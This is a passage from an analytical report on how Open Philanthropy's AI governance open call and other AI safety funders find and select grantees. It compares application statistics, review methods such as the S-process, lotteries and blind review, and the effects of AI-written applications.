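Other donors also knew the center. Founders Pledge's *Center for Responsible Innovation* recommends it to entrepreneurs who have promised to give money away. The page dates from late 2024, around the time of Open Philanthropy's grant. The two funders may have found the center separately, or one may have told the other about it. Either way, Open Philanthropy's staff might well have heard of it without an application form.

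Someone checking a first-time grantee could take these steps:

1. Look up the earlier jobs of the people who lead the project, and see whether any were at an organization that the funder supported.
2. Search the alumni lists of the main fellowships for their names.
3. Look for funders on the organization's website and in its annual reports, and search for grants to nonprofits that manage money on its behalf.
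4. Compare the dates, because a connection that began after the application says nothing about how the applicant found the call.

For the Tony Blair Institute, that would mean checking whether Mökander had worked with an existing grantee before 2024, and for Good Ancestors, finding out who funded its Australian policy work before Open Philanthropy did.

The call may have been necessary even for grantees with ties to funded organizations. A former fellow who starts a project, for example, may have no easy way to reach a grant investigator. Few people work on catastrophic AI risk, so most qualified applicants probably know somebody at a funded organization. First-time grantees with no visible tie would be the clearest evidence that the call widened Open Philanthropy's reach, but identifying them takes much more work than sorting the database by name.

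### What the database leaves out

The biggest gap in the records is that they don't show whether each governance grant came through the open call or began with an invitation. Coefficient Giving said that it had funded applications from the governance call, but none of the records in the table mentions the call, though the funder did mention the technical safety call on Redwood Research's grant. A governance grant may therefore have come through the call even if its record doesn't mention it. A database column showing how each grant began would fill this gap for every governance grant.

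Grants also appear in Good Ventures' *Grants Database* after a delay. An earlier copy has 2,259 grants, only six of them from June 2025. A later copy has 2,289, and the additions include the June grants to OpenMined and the Center for a New American Security, which total $19.3 million, about 30% of all the money in the main table. Someone using the earlier copy would have concluded that established grantees received much less than they did. The call stayed open until January 2026, and its last grants could easily have appeared months later.

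Tax filings can reveal some grants that the funder left out of its database. Grantable (2026), a grant-search company, counted 493 grants worth $357.5 million, across all causes, in the Good Ventures Foundation's filing for 2024. A researcher could check that filing for AI policy groups that are not in the database. This would miss grants paid by another partner or by the other philanthropists who received applications through the call. Finding those would require each donor's filings, and some donors may not have to publish any.

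These records omit rejected applicants, so they can't show whether people the staff already knew had a better chance of being funded. Suppose the call funded 12 applicants the staff had never heard of and eight they already knew. If 300 strangers and 20 familiar people had applied, 4% of the strangers and 40% of the familiar applicants were funded. If only 30 strangers had applied, the rate would have been 40% for both groups.

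## What applicants and critics say

Coefficient Giving has not said who applied to the governance call or how many did, and no applicant appears to have published a full account of the process. The public comments come from a few people who sought money from Open Philanthropy, from its staff, and from people who write about AI safety funding.

Many of the applicants and critics wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum or on LessWrong, a related discussion site, so they already belonged to the audience that heard about the call first. A law professor who applied, received a short refusal and went back to other work would have little reason to post there. Among those who did write, refused applicants want the decision to look mistaken, and grantees who hope for another grant have a reason to be polite.

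### A refusal with reasons but no scores

The most detailed account concerns the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that lobbied Congress on AI safety. In June 2025, when the center could no longer pay its staff, its head published Open Philanthropy's rejection email. The email doesn't mention the open call, and the center may have applied some other way. It is still a rare example of the funder explaining a decision about AI policy work.

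Open Philanthropy staff praised the center's policy ideas and said its lobbying record was better than they had first thought. But they doubted its political skill and decided that its impact did not clear their "especially high bar" for groups with the legal freedom to lobby. They explained that money for such groups is scarce because donors get less favorable tax treatment when they give to them, and that several other advocacy groups were also doing great work.

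The center's head objected that the email contained no scores or benchmarks, so he couldn't tell how far short his group had fallen. He compared the email with the six criteria Open Philanthropy had published for governance grants and could connect it to at most three: theory of change, track record and cost-effectiveness. He found nothing about strategic judgment, risks or scale. He had never learned how many meetings with officials, edits to bills or press mentions a funder expected for $2 million. He wrote that if he had known this in 2023, he might have turned the work down or changed what the center did.

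He had just lost his organization, and he had argued in a series of posts that donors should favor advocacy over research. But readers can check the email, and it supports his narrower complaint that the funder gave him no measurable standard, though it is not evidence that the decision was wrong. Staff did give reasons, and some of them, such as the shortage of donors for lobbying groups, had little to do with the center's quality.

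He also reported that a senior director at the Brookings Institution, a large Washington think tank, negotiated with Open Philanthropy for several weeks over a project to communicate AI safety to the public. Open Philanthropy then turned the project down without a detailed explanation. The director had more than 15 years' experience in public advocacy. This account is secondhand, but it describes the kind of newcomer the governance call's text seemed to favor, someone with a strong record in another field.

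Apart Research, an AI safety group that had received grants from Open Philanthropy, complained of "somewhat limited engagement" from the funder and said it had missed the chance to respond to the staff's doubts. Apart wrote this while raising money at the last minute and needed to explain the shortfall to other donors, but as a grantee it also had a reason not to exaggerate. Its complaint suggests that limited feedback was a problem for some existing grantees as well as for groups the funder didn't know.

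Open Philanthropy gave the number of expressions of interest it expected as its reason for not commenting on most of them. That reason is much weaker for applicants whom staff have spent weeks investigating. If 500 people sent a first form and staff later refused 20 after a long investigation, fifteen minutes of feedback for each of the 500 would take 125 hours, while an hour for each of the 20 would take 20 hours. Investigators would also have specific reasons to give the 20.

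### Would a scoring system help newcomers?

The center's head wanted AI safety funders to write down how they score applications. He had spent five years at HomeBase, an organization that ran yearly funding competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. A program that moved people quickly into housing could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance, and two for helping them raise their income. Independent judges rated what the organizers could not count. HomeBase then averaged the ratings, ranked the applications and published the scores.

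Under his proposal, staff at AI funders could overrule a score if they explained why. He also thought the cost was manageable. By his figures, Open Philanthropy gave more than $100 million a year to AI governance, and a typical foundation spends 11% to 15% on overhead. Five percent of that overhead would be at least $550,000 a year, enough to pay a couple of full-time staff to design and explain the scoring.

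One grantmaker he spoke with worried that applicants would try to raise their scores without doing useful work. If a funder counted meetings with Congress, a group could arrange hundreds of useless ones with junior staff. The center's head replied that the funder could also score the quality of meetings, and that cheating on a detailed five-page form would rarely be worth the trouble for a $1 million grant.

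His examples from homelessness services are easier cases than AI governance, because a clean bed directly helps the person who sleeps in it, while a meeting is only useful if it eventually changes a law or a decision. He conceded a version of this when he wrote that nobody could say what would make a governance paper "successful", because the catastrophe it aims to prevent either happens or doesn't. This weakens the case for awarding points for results, but a funder could still publish how much weight it gives each criterion.

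Whether published weights would help newcomers depends on what earns points. If track record were worth 30 points out of 100, and an established think tank earned 25 of them while a new group earned five, the new group would have to score 20 points higher on everything else to tie. The center's head suggested giving points for relevant experience on an applicant's team, which would help a professional lobbyist new to this funder and hurt a young researcher. With published weights, outsiders could at least see such a preference and dispute it. Under Open Philanthropy's holistic review, they knew that track record mattered but not how much.

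### Do the reviewers think alike?

He also objected that the people who review AI safety applications have similar backgrounds. He checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of the AI safety grantmakers at five funders, including Open Philanthropy, and found nobody who had previously made grants at a foundation outside the effective altruism movement. In an earlier count, he had found about four people with research backgrounds for every political advocate. He sent a draft to all five funders a week before publishing it, and said their corrections did not change his main point.

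His census measured work experience, and people with similar careers can disagree. Open Philanthropy welcomed applicants who disagreed with its staff and said it might ask outside advisers to help review applications to the governance call. It did not name any advisers. People from other professions could have corrected for a narrow staff, but people from the same circle would have reinforced its narrowness.

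Part of the explanation is that very few people work as AI safety grantmakers. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that there were perhaps 30 to 60 worldwide and that they would soon direct more than $1 billion a year, or roughly $17 million to $33 million each. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also says there are too few grantmakers. Neither source is neutral, since Hazell had announced the governance call as a member of the funder's staff and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it is funded largely by grants. But their claim fits the funder's admission that applications had overwhelmed its governance team.

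Open Philanthropy had trouble hiring, too. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, wrote in reply to a critic that his team had been understaffed for a year or two, partly because it struggled to hire technically skilled grantmakers. The center's head thought the solution was to hire from politics and traditional philanthropy. He pointed out that many experienced people in Washington were looking for work in mid-2025. They could judge a lobbying plan, though they would probably need help with a proposal on securing model weights.

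Overworked reviewers take shortcuts. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) described reviewing applications for a different funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He worked well beyond the required hours but could not seriously investigate every promising application, and wrote that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable". Favoring known names and respected institutions is an obvious shortcut and may be fairly accurate, but reviewers who use it are most likely to misjudge unknown applicants with good ideas.

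### Knowing the right people

Known applicants can also have an advantage because grantmakers ask other people about them. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists questions about an applicant's fitness for a project, including what their references look like and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. These are sensible questions that most employers ask, but praise from someone the grantmaker trusts counts for more than praise from a stranger, so two equally able applicants can have references of very different value.

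Open Philanthropy also funded researchers indirectly through another invitation-only program. It gave $12 million to FAR.AI, a safety research organization, for grants to academics and independent researchers. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* explained that the organization could consider only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it had limited capacity to evaluate others. FAR.AI planned to open public calls later.

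On the Effective Altruism Forum, a person who had submitted a project idea asked for feedback. Someone who worked on hiring, apparently at Open Philanthropy, replied that recruiters did not normally review project proposals, and suggested contacting people from programs such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, or going to career events around effective altruism conferences and city groups. The advice was friendly and practical, but it sent the applicant to two of Open Philanthropy's existing grantees and to a movement the funder already drew on.

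Some people who could have applied did not know they were eligible. An Open Philanthropy staff member wrote in a forum discussion that the funder planned to give a group called Arb $5,000 toward an overview of AI safety research. Staff had found the project through a public post, after Arb had raised about $10,000. The staff member said the project would have qualified for the capacity-building call, and worried that other potential applicants did not know about that call or how much it covered. If people who already discussed AI safety online missed it, a political scientist with no connection to these forums was even less likely to find it.

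Favaloro said that when his team looked for technical safety projects it had overlooked, it was "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent ones were ready to fund. This is useful evidence that the funder was missing few of the projects his colleagues could find, but weaker evidence about projects nobody had proposed yet. The technical team's giving grew after its open call, which suggests that a public offer of money can bring out projects that a search would miss.

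### Political limits on the main donor

Another complaint is that Open Philanthropy's largest donor, Good Ventures, would not fund some kinds of work, whatever the staff thought of it. In *lukeprog's quick takes* (lukeprog is his username), Muehlhauser wrote a short post to correct what he saw as misconceptions about which AI projects Open Philanthropy supported. He explained that it could not do everything and refused most opportunities for many different reasons, so nobody should infer the reason from the refusal alone. A commenter replied that Good Ventures seemed to have "a very limited appetite" for right-of-center organizations.

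The commenter was guessing from the outside, but if the guess was right, a conservative think tank could impress Open Philanthropy's staff and still get nothing from the main source of money. The governance call's page welcomed proposals from across the political spectrum. This is consistent with the guess, because staff could recommend a project to other, smaller donors.

Open Philanthropy's partners accepted a very high share of its recommendations, but that would not reveal a limit on funding right-of-center groups, because staff have little reason to recommend a grant they expect a donor to reject. A better test would be to count how many right-of-center groups applied and how many passed the staff's own review, and to find out who eventually funded them.

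Coefficient Giving has partly accepted the criticism. It wrote that many of the most promising policy organizations need more varied donors, because the source of a group's money affects its influence. A conservative group benefits from recognizably conservative donors, and a group working on European policy from European ones. This is a good argument for bringing in more donors, but it could also give staff a reason to pass over a conservative applicant who has not yet found any.

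### When several funders say no

Critics also worry that a refusal from the biggest funder discourages the others. This may have happened to the Center for AI Policy, which Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures also turned down. Longview praised the center's work but said its donors could not afford to fund all the better opportunities it had. A reviewer for the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the clearest sign of shared judgment, admitting to not being a Washington insider and to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me".

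None of these replies cited Open Philanthropy's decision, and the Long-Term Future Fund sent its rejection in March 2024, before the governance call opened. The funders may have independently reached the same conclusion about a group with real weaknesses, or they may have asked the same few people in Washington.

An applicant's chance of funding depends heavily on how independently funders decide. If five funders each have a 20% chance of saying yes and decide independently, the applicant has a 67% chance of at least one grant. If all five follow the same adviser's recommendation, the chance stays at 20%. Real funders are somewhere between these extremes.

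Muehlhauser's advice not to read too much into a refusal would help here if other funders followed it. A funder could make the advice easier to follow by saying when it refused because of budget, tax status or its donors' wishes rather than quality. Open Philanthropy's email to the center did some of this, but it also included the staff's doubts about the center's political skill, which another donor would probably notice first.

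### A few groups in Washington

The closure of the Center for AI Policy left one fewer advocacy group in a small field. A year later, in July 2026, Leicht argued in *The Flood* that the field's small size would become a serious problem. He expected employees of leading AI companies, many of whom wanted better AI policy, to become very rich when their companies went public. But only a handful of Washington organizations had the advocacy arms, political action committees and contacts in Congress to use their money, and most of those groups used similar tactics. New donors could overfund them and provoke a backlash, or give nothing.

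Leicht's main example was the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing center. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. He thought these groups expected a better deal later and were tied to a broad alliance, including labor unions and child safety campaigners, that would never accept the trade.

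He admitted that he liked the draft, and he thought it would probably have failed anyway. He did not know how many supporters the campaign had scared away. His larger worry, that politicians will stop proposing compromises, is plausible but hard to check. He did not blame the groups, since each organization has to choose a strategy, but he wanted more organizations with different strategies.

Leicht was writing about political donations, not the governance call, but one of his examples, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was an Open Philanthropy grantee. Open Philanthropy had therefore helped build one of the groups that could now absorb much larger sums. Leicht described how the biggest networks gain influence, contacts and a track record, which help them raise more money. The governance call's preference for proven, existing organizations would have done little to interrupt that cycle.

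The funder had reason to be cautious, because a clumsy advocacy group can damage everyone else's relations with officials, and a weak organization adds little just by being different. The email to the Center for AI Policy also suggested a simpler cause of the shortage: few donors would pay for lobbying at all. If that was the main obstacle, Leicht's newly rich donors could remove it, provided suitable groups already existed when the money arrived.

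### Would new donors be independent?

More donors would give applicants more chances, but the donors could all run short of money at the same time. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), a list of questions written for an October strategy summit, begins with the chance that leading AI companies will lose most of their value, say 80%, within two years. Chen suspected that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the field's largest donors, had a lot of their wealth tied to AI, as the companies' employees do. A donor with half their wealth in AI companies would lose 40% of their total wealth in such a crash.

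The people Chen consulted did not dismiss the risk. One said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had estimated it at 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. Another thought the loss might not matter much, because AI safety funding could be less valuable if AI stalled. That may be true for research on systems that would no longer arrive soon, but a new policy group whose first grant was about to run out would still need money.

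Chen has a stake in how the field funds new projects. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he discussed his incubator for software projects with Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, who planned a better version of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's system for allocating grants. Both men were building alternatives to the existing funders, so they had reason to see gaps. They also knew the field's donors well. Chen's question about a crash applies to their own projects as much as to Coefficient Giving's.

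## What research and other funders' open calls show

Public science agencies have awarded funding by open competition for decades, and researchers have studied how unfamiliar ideas and unknown applicants fare in those competitions. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where results are easier to measure than in policy.

### New ideas and familiar people

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and colleagues set up a grant competition at a leading research university. They randomly assigned 15 medical proposals to each of 142 reviewers, who scored them without knowing who had written them. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, possibly because experts notice more flaws in work they know well.

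If AI governance staff react the same way, an open call could attract unusual ideas that reviewers then mark down. Some of that caution would be reasonable, because a badly designed policy can do damage.

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied nearly 100,000 applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. She counted an applicant as connected to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work, and measured the quality of proposals by the research that applicants later published. Reviewers favored connected applicants, but they also judged those applicants' proposals more accurately than other proposals. On balance, the benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

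Li's result is a reason for caution about replacing informed reviewers with neutral but less informed ones. It is less reassuring about AI governance, because Li could check reviewers' decisions against later publications and a funder of policy work has no comparable record. Such a funder can't easily tell whether its staff favor people they know because of good information or out of habit.

### Who responds, and what it costs them

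A funder can use a targeted call to draw people into a neglected subject. But in *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied NIH calls on particular topics and found that it took a lot of money to move scientists even slightly from their usual work. The scientists who pursued these grants tended to be more productive, though, which may have more than made up for the cost.

Policy researchers can probably change subject more easily than laboratory scientists. A law professor doesn't need a new laboratory to write about AI accidents, though she needs time to learn how the technology works. The most likely newcomers are still people who can apply skills they already have.

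Applying also takes researchers' time. Herbert, Barnett, Clarke and colleagues (2013) surveyed Australian medical researchers for *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*. A new proposal took an average of 38 working days, and the 3,727 proposals submitted to the country's main medical research funder in one year took about 550 working years. About one in five succeeded, and spending longer on a proposal did not noticeably improve its chances.

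The 38 days that Herbert and colleagues reported come to about 300 hours, at eight hours a day. By Open Philanthropy's estimates, an applicant to the governance call spent at most 27 hours on the form, the proposal and the investigation together. Its short first form therefore avoided most of the wasted time that Herbert and colleagues found. The remaining work was probably harder on independent applicants than on university staff, who usually draw a salary while they write.

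### Britain's safety grants

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some numbers that Open Philanthropy has not. Its Alignment Project funds AI alignment research, and the call welcomed people just beginning to explore the subject, according to the government's grants listing, *The Alignment Project*.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners included economists at Yale and MIT who study incentives and planned to apply incentive theory to controlling AI. This fits Myers's finding, since the economists could enter a new field without giving up their old methods.

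The winners came from fewer countries than the applicants. The government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* places the 60 projects in eight countries. If 100 of the 800 applications came from the other 34 countries with applicants, seven or eight would have won at the average success rate, and getting none would be unlikely by chance. If only 20 did, one or two would have won, and getting none could easily be bad luck. AISI would have to publish applications by country to show whether chance explains the result.

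AISI said in February 2026 that it would open a second round that summer. By August its website listed the project as closed, and AISI said it was "unlikely" to run a similar program in 2026.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) Systemic Safety Grants were closer to governance. According to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*, AISI received more than 300 applications, which more than 150 outside reviewers reduced to 82. After a panel assessed these, AISI chose 20 for grants of up to £200,000 each. The projects included training union workers about AI risks, studying the use of AI agents in judicial decisions, and learning from AI safety incidents. Several would have had difficulty meeting Open Philanthropy's requirement of a link to global catastrophe.

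AISI used at least one reviewer for roughly every two applications, with help from Britain's public research funding agencies, while Open Philanthropy relied mainly on a small staff. AISI also received applications from abroad, but nearly all the project leads worked at British institutions.

AISI also runs a Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 and starts with an expression of interest. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, applicants should propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This makes additionality an explicit criterion, though every applicant has a reason to claim to meet it. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, which a university can manage more easily than a new organization with no savings.

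### Humanity AI

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including Ford and MacArthur, plans to spend $500 million over five years. fundsforNGOs (2026), a news site for nonprofits, reported that the coalition awarded its first grants by invitation. The site also reported that twelve organizations shared $8 million and received $500,000 each, though twelve grants of that size total only $6 million. It counted $3 million for a project on public understanding of AI separately from the $8 million.

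The figures in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* are consistent. Ten organizations received $500,000 each, and the $3 million was part of the $8 million. Ford did not explain how the Humanity AI coalition chose the recipients, but said the recipients had already shown they could shape the conversation about AI. The grants were probably made by invitation, although the only direct report of this contains mistakes.

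On 10 September 2026 the Humanity AI coalition opened a $10 million call with a deadline of 21 October. The call invited people who had "not typically seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI" (Humanity AI, 2026). This appeals to outsiders more directly than anything in Open Philanthropy's governance call, which suggested that applicants familiar with its staff's perspective would do better.

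Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) requires projects to be led by the communities that AI affects and to concern education, work and the economy, or the arts and humanities. For example, teachers might draft AI rules for schools, or workers might challenge surveillance by their employer. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million, so the budget would pay for between 10 and 133 of them. The lead organization must be an American charity, although an individual can apply through one. Applicants can check their eligibility with an online tool.

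Humanity AI excluded projects that are only research. A legal analysis of AI regulation would be better suited to Open Philanthropy's governance call, which closed in January, while a union organizing against workplace AI would be better suited to Humanity AI's. The new call brings in people and topics that Open Philanthropy's left out, but it does not replace it. It accounts for only 2% of the coalition's planned $500 million, so the coalition's effect on the field will depend mostly on how the foundations give away the rest.

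### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, on which grants to make. It takes open applications and chooses among them with the S-process, short for "simulation process". Evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, each judge how much good an extra dollar to each applicant would do at different levels of funding. An extra dollar usually does less good as an applicant receives more, because the first dollars pay for its most important work. Plotted on a graph, these judgments form a curve for each applicant.

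Software then combines the curves using two rules (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Each evaluator funds whatever they value most. When several want to fund the same thing, they split the cost in proportion to how much money each is giving away.

Suppose Ana has $200,000 to allocate and Ben has $100,000. The table shows how many units of good each of them expects per dollar.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
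| Project X, first $90,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Project X, next $60,000 | 6 | 2 |
| Project Y, first $100,000 | 4 | 1 |
| Project Z, first $100,000 | 1 | 5 |

Ana and Ben both want to fund the first $90,000 of Project X, so Ana pays $60,000 and Ben pays $30,000. Ben now prefers Project Z and spends his last $70,000 on it. Ana alone pays for the next $60,000 of Project X, then gives her remaining $80,000 to Project Y. In the end, X receives $150,000, Y receives $80,000 and Z receives $70,000.

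A committee that funded only what both members rated at 4 or more would have stopped after the first $90,000. In the S-process, Y and Z each needed only one supporter, which helps an unusual applicant, particularly if most reviewers mark down novel ideas, as Boudreau and colleagues found.

The donor sets Ana's and Ben's budgets using a similar set of curves. For each evaluator, the donor judges how much good the next dollar would do if that evaluator allocated it, so an evaluator the donor trusts more gets a larger budget.

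#### What happened in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.33 million for 89 organizations in 2025, an average of about $386,000 each, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The total was well above its estimate of $10 million to $20 million. Twelve recommenders worked in three groups, the Main, Fairness and Freedom tracks. SFF also averaged their judgments to simulate an extra recommender.

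The recommenders disagreed a lot. The Centre for the Governance of AI received nothing from the Main Track and $7,000 from the Freedom Track, but $318,000 from the Fairness Track and $431,000 from the simulated recommender. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, received $777,000, with support from both the Main and Freedom tracks. So Tallinn supported at least one right-leaning group, a kind that some people thought Open Philanthropy's main donor avoided.

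SFF also recommended $369,000 for ILINA, an AI safety program in Kenya, and $336,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub. None of the 19 recipients in the table of Open Philanthropy's governance grants appears to be in Africa or Asia.

But at least seven of those 19 recipients were also on SFF's 2025 list of grantees, including RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. These may be the strongest groups in a small field. The overlap could also reflect shared contacts, because most of the people who judge SFF applications come from the same community as the applicants.

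#### Too many applications

SFF added a first stage to filter applications. In 2026 about 40 people, whom SFF calls speculators, each had a budget of around $250,000 for quick initial grants, according to Shapira (2026), one of that year's recommenders. An application that received one of these grants was guaranteed consideration in the main round. Recommenders could also add other applications.

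More than 200 applications remained after this filter. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, wrote that the process was "clearly breaking down". SFF asked recommenders to spend about 30 hours on the round and to become familiar with every application. For 200 applications, that leaves nine minutes each, before any discussion or detailed investigation. Mowshowitz again spent longer than SFF asked and still felt short of time.

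In 2021 he struggled to find worthy applications, but he found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025. So Open Philanthropy's governance team was not the only one to receive more good proposals than it could handle.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, whose organization helped build SFF's software, launched Lightcone Commons in 2026 to offer the S-process to more donors. He expected $15 million to $25 million in the first round and planned a round every three months. The early donors included Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, so an applicant Coefficient Giving had turned down might still receive Moskovitz's money by convincing a different evaluator. Lightcone Commons has decided its first grants, but it's too early to know how well the projects will do.

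The application has four required sections, covering the project, the use of the money, the people involved and the practical details. Individuals, charities and companies in most countries can apply, and late applications go into the next round. Lightcone also imported applications recently made to three other funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund. One application can therefore reach many donors, while Open Philanthropy's applicants could reach other donors only if its staff passed on their materials.

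Habryka tried to solve the problem Mowshowitz described by letting evaluators ignore subjects they don't know and having a screening team read and label every application. This should give a specialist in law or diplomacy more time for each relevant proposal. But a good project outside every evaluator's interests may receive no serious attention.

The choice of evaluators is less open. Donors can bring their own, but Habryka personally selects the rest. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors allocate through them, so an evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000. This rewards evaluators for winning donors' trust, but not necessarily for finding unknown applicants.

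### Which figures are comparable?

The table includes ACX Grants, a program run by the blog Astral Codex Ten that funds projects in many fields. The program's numbers come from the blog's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025).

| Call | Applications | Funded | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over 800 | 60 | Under 7.5% |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Over 300 | 20 | Under 7% |
| ACX Grants 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6% |
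| Open Philanthropy's 2021 outreach call, first year | 94 | 25 | 27% |
| Open Philanthropy's governance call | Not published | Not published | Unknown |

The outreach call funded a much larger share, but it was a small program on a narrow subject. AISI's numbers would be the best comparison for the governance call, because both funders used a short first stage and received applications from many kinds of institution. About 13% of applications passed that stage in the Alignment Project, and about 27% did in the Systemic Safety Grants. If Coefficient Giving published how many expressions of interest led to full proposals, outsiders could judge whether its staff were unusually strict.

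A high rejection rate does not show that a call broadened the field, and neither does a high number of first-time grantees if the funder is new. The Systemic Safety Grants were AISI's first grant program, so every recipient was a first-time AISI grantee. SFF's published lists are more useful because anyone can compare recipients from year to year.

### When AI writes the application

Open calls rely partly on the effort of applying to deter people with no real plan, who often won't fill in a form that takes an hour. An AI system can complete that form in minutes, but staff still have to read it.

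FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* quotes Anil Chaudhry, an adviser at the US Department of Transportation, who said in October 2026 that requests to industry that once drew perhaps 10 responses now drew 500, because "everybody puts it in a chatbot". At 15 minutes each, reading 500 responses takes 125 hours, compared with two and a half hours for 10. If only 10 of the 500 are serious, reviewers spend 12.5 hours per serious response, up from 15 minutes.

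Chaudhry was giving rough figures from memory, and they describe companies that sell to government, which can bid on hundreds of contracts with much the same text. People seeking AI governance grants are unlikely to have that many new ideas. A grantmaker may therefore see a much smaller increase, but even a tripling would be hard for a team already short of time.

Automatic screening can reduce the reading staff have to do. Suppose 20 of 500 proposals are good, and a filter removes 90% of the weak ones and 5% of the good ones. Staff would then read 67 proposals instead of 500, and would lose one good one. But the filter's mistakes may affect some applicants more than others. Someone who writes in English as a second language has a good reason to use AI for the text, and a filter that looks for AI writing could reject that person's sound idea.

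The Defense Department warned companies that it might use AI to summarize proposals and look for weaknesses, though officials would make every final decision. A construction lawyer, Michael Brewer, objected that AI could misstate details that affect who wins. That would be a problem for grants too, since a tired reviewer may read only the summary. SFF's recommenders had better AI tools in 2026, which Mowshowitz found a great help, but the process was still under strain.

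AI also makes good writing weaker evidence of ability. Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies how it could distinguish "genuine, demonstrated hands-on capability" from text produced by AI. A grantmaker could ask for past work or call references, but both favor people with a record and contacts. Short interviews would be fairer to applicants without them, though 100 interviews of 20 minutes take more than 33 hours.

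AI can also help researchers who have never written a grant proposal produce a clear one without a professional fundraiser. Funders would preserve that benefit if they judged the idea and the applicant's understanding of it, regardless of who or what wrote the text.

### Regranting

In regranting, a donor gives several people their own budgets and lets them make grants without a central team's approval. Applicants then have several routes to funding, and the funder needs fewer staff.

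Shapira explained, for example, that SFF's speculators receive larger budgets in later rounds if they identify great projects. Lightcone Commons has a similar system, in which a grantor can act immediately. If she gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 from that round goes back into her budget, so she can take a risk on an unknown project.

According to SFF's 2025 figures, speculators had awarded about $7.7 million to organizations that recommenders later supported, and only $590,000 of this was more than the recommenders thought those organizations should get. The $590,000 figure overstates how closely the speculators agreed with them, because it covers only seven organizations that did receive a recommendation and leaves out any group that the recommenders rejected completely.

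The two groups of judges also overlap. Nate Soares and Mowshowitz were recommenders in 2025 and are on Shapira's list of speculators for 2026. Regranting broadens access most when the people with budgets know different applicants, for example when one knows trade lawyers and another knows officials in Nairobi.

### Partial lotteries

Reviewers often disagree about which good proposals are best. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer, Filut and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to judge 25 NIH applications, all of which had eventually won funding. The reviewers' ratings showed essentially no agreement about which applications were better.

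In a partial lottery, a funder accepts the clearly excellent proposals, rejects the clearly weak ones and chooses among the rest at random. Suppose a funder can make 20 grants and receives 100 proposals, of which 10 are excellent, 50 are weak and 40 are in between. It would fund the 10 excellent proposals and choose 10 of the 40 by lottery. If staff knew 10 of those 40 applicants and chose by familiarity, those 10 could get all the remaining grants. By lottery, they would get two or three on average.

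Applicants may accept the use of a lottery to award grants. Liu, Choy, Clarke and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed applicants to a New Zealand health research funder that already used a lottery for one type of grant. Of the 126 who replied, 63% supported using a lottery for that type of grant, but only 40% supported it for other types.

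Before holding a lottery for AI policy grants, staff would still have to read every application and remove any project that might do harm. A lottery could also attract more AI-written entries, because a merely adequate proposal would have a real chance of winning.

### Blind first stages

A funder could also hide applicants' names at the first stage. Nakamura, Mann, Lindner and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,200 NIH applications in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers on peer review outcomes*. With names visible, white applicants scored better than Black applicants. Removing names and other identifying details cut the gap by about half, because white applicants' scores got worse while Black applicants' scores did not change.

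This suggests that some applicants had been getting higher scores partly because of who they were, though the researchers also considered that redaction may have weakened carefully written applications. Reviewers could still sometimes guess an applicant's identity. AI governance has far fewer researchers, so reviewers there would probably guess correctly more often.

Open Philanthropy would have had to reorganize its form to hide applicants' names from reviewers, because most of what staff looked for at that stage concerned the applicant. It could have judged the idea first and looked at the applicant's record only if the idea passed. The spread of AI writing makes reviewing without names harder, because the reviewer has only the text to judge.

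### Reasons for refusal

Publishing reasons for refusal is the easiest of these changes. Astral Codex Ten rejected 612 applications in 2025 and explained some of the general reasons: it lacked money, had complicated conflicts of interest, could not investigate some ideas deeply enough, or had a different approach to grantmaking. Applicants could see from the list that a refusal did not always mean the idea was bad, but not which reason applied to them.

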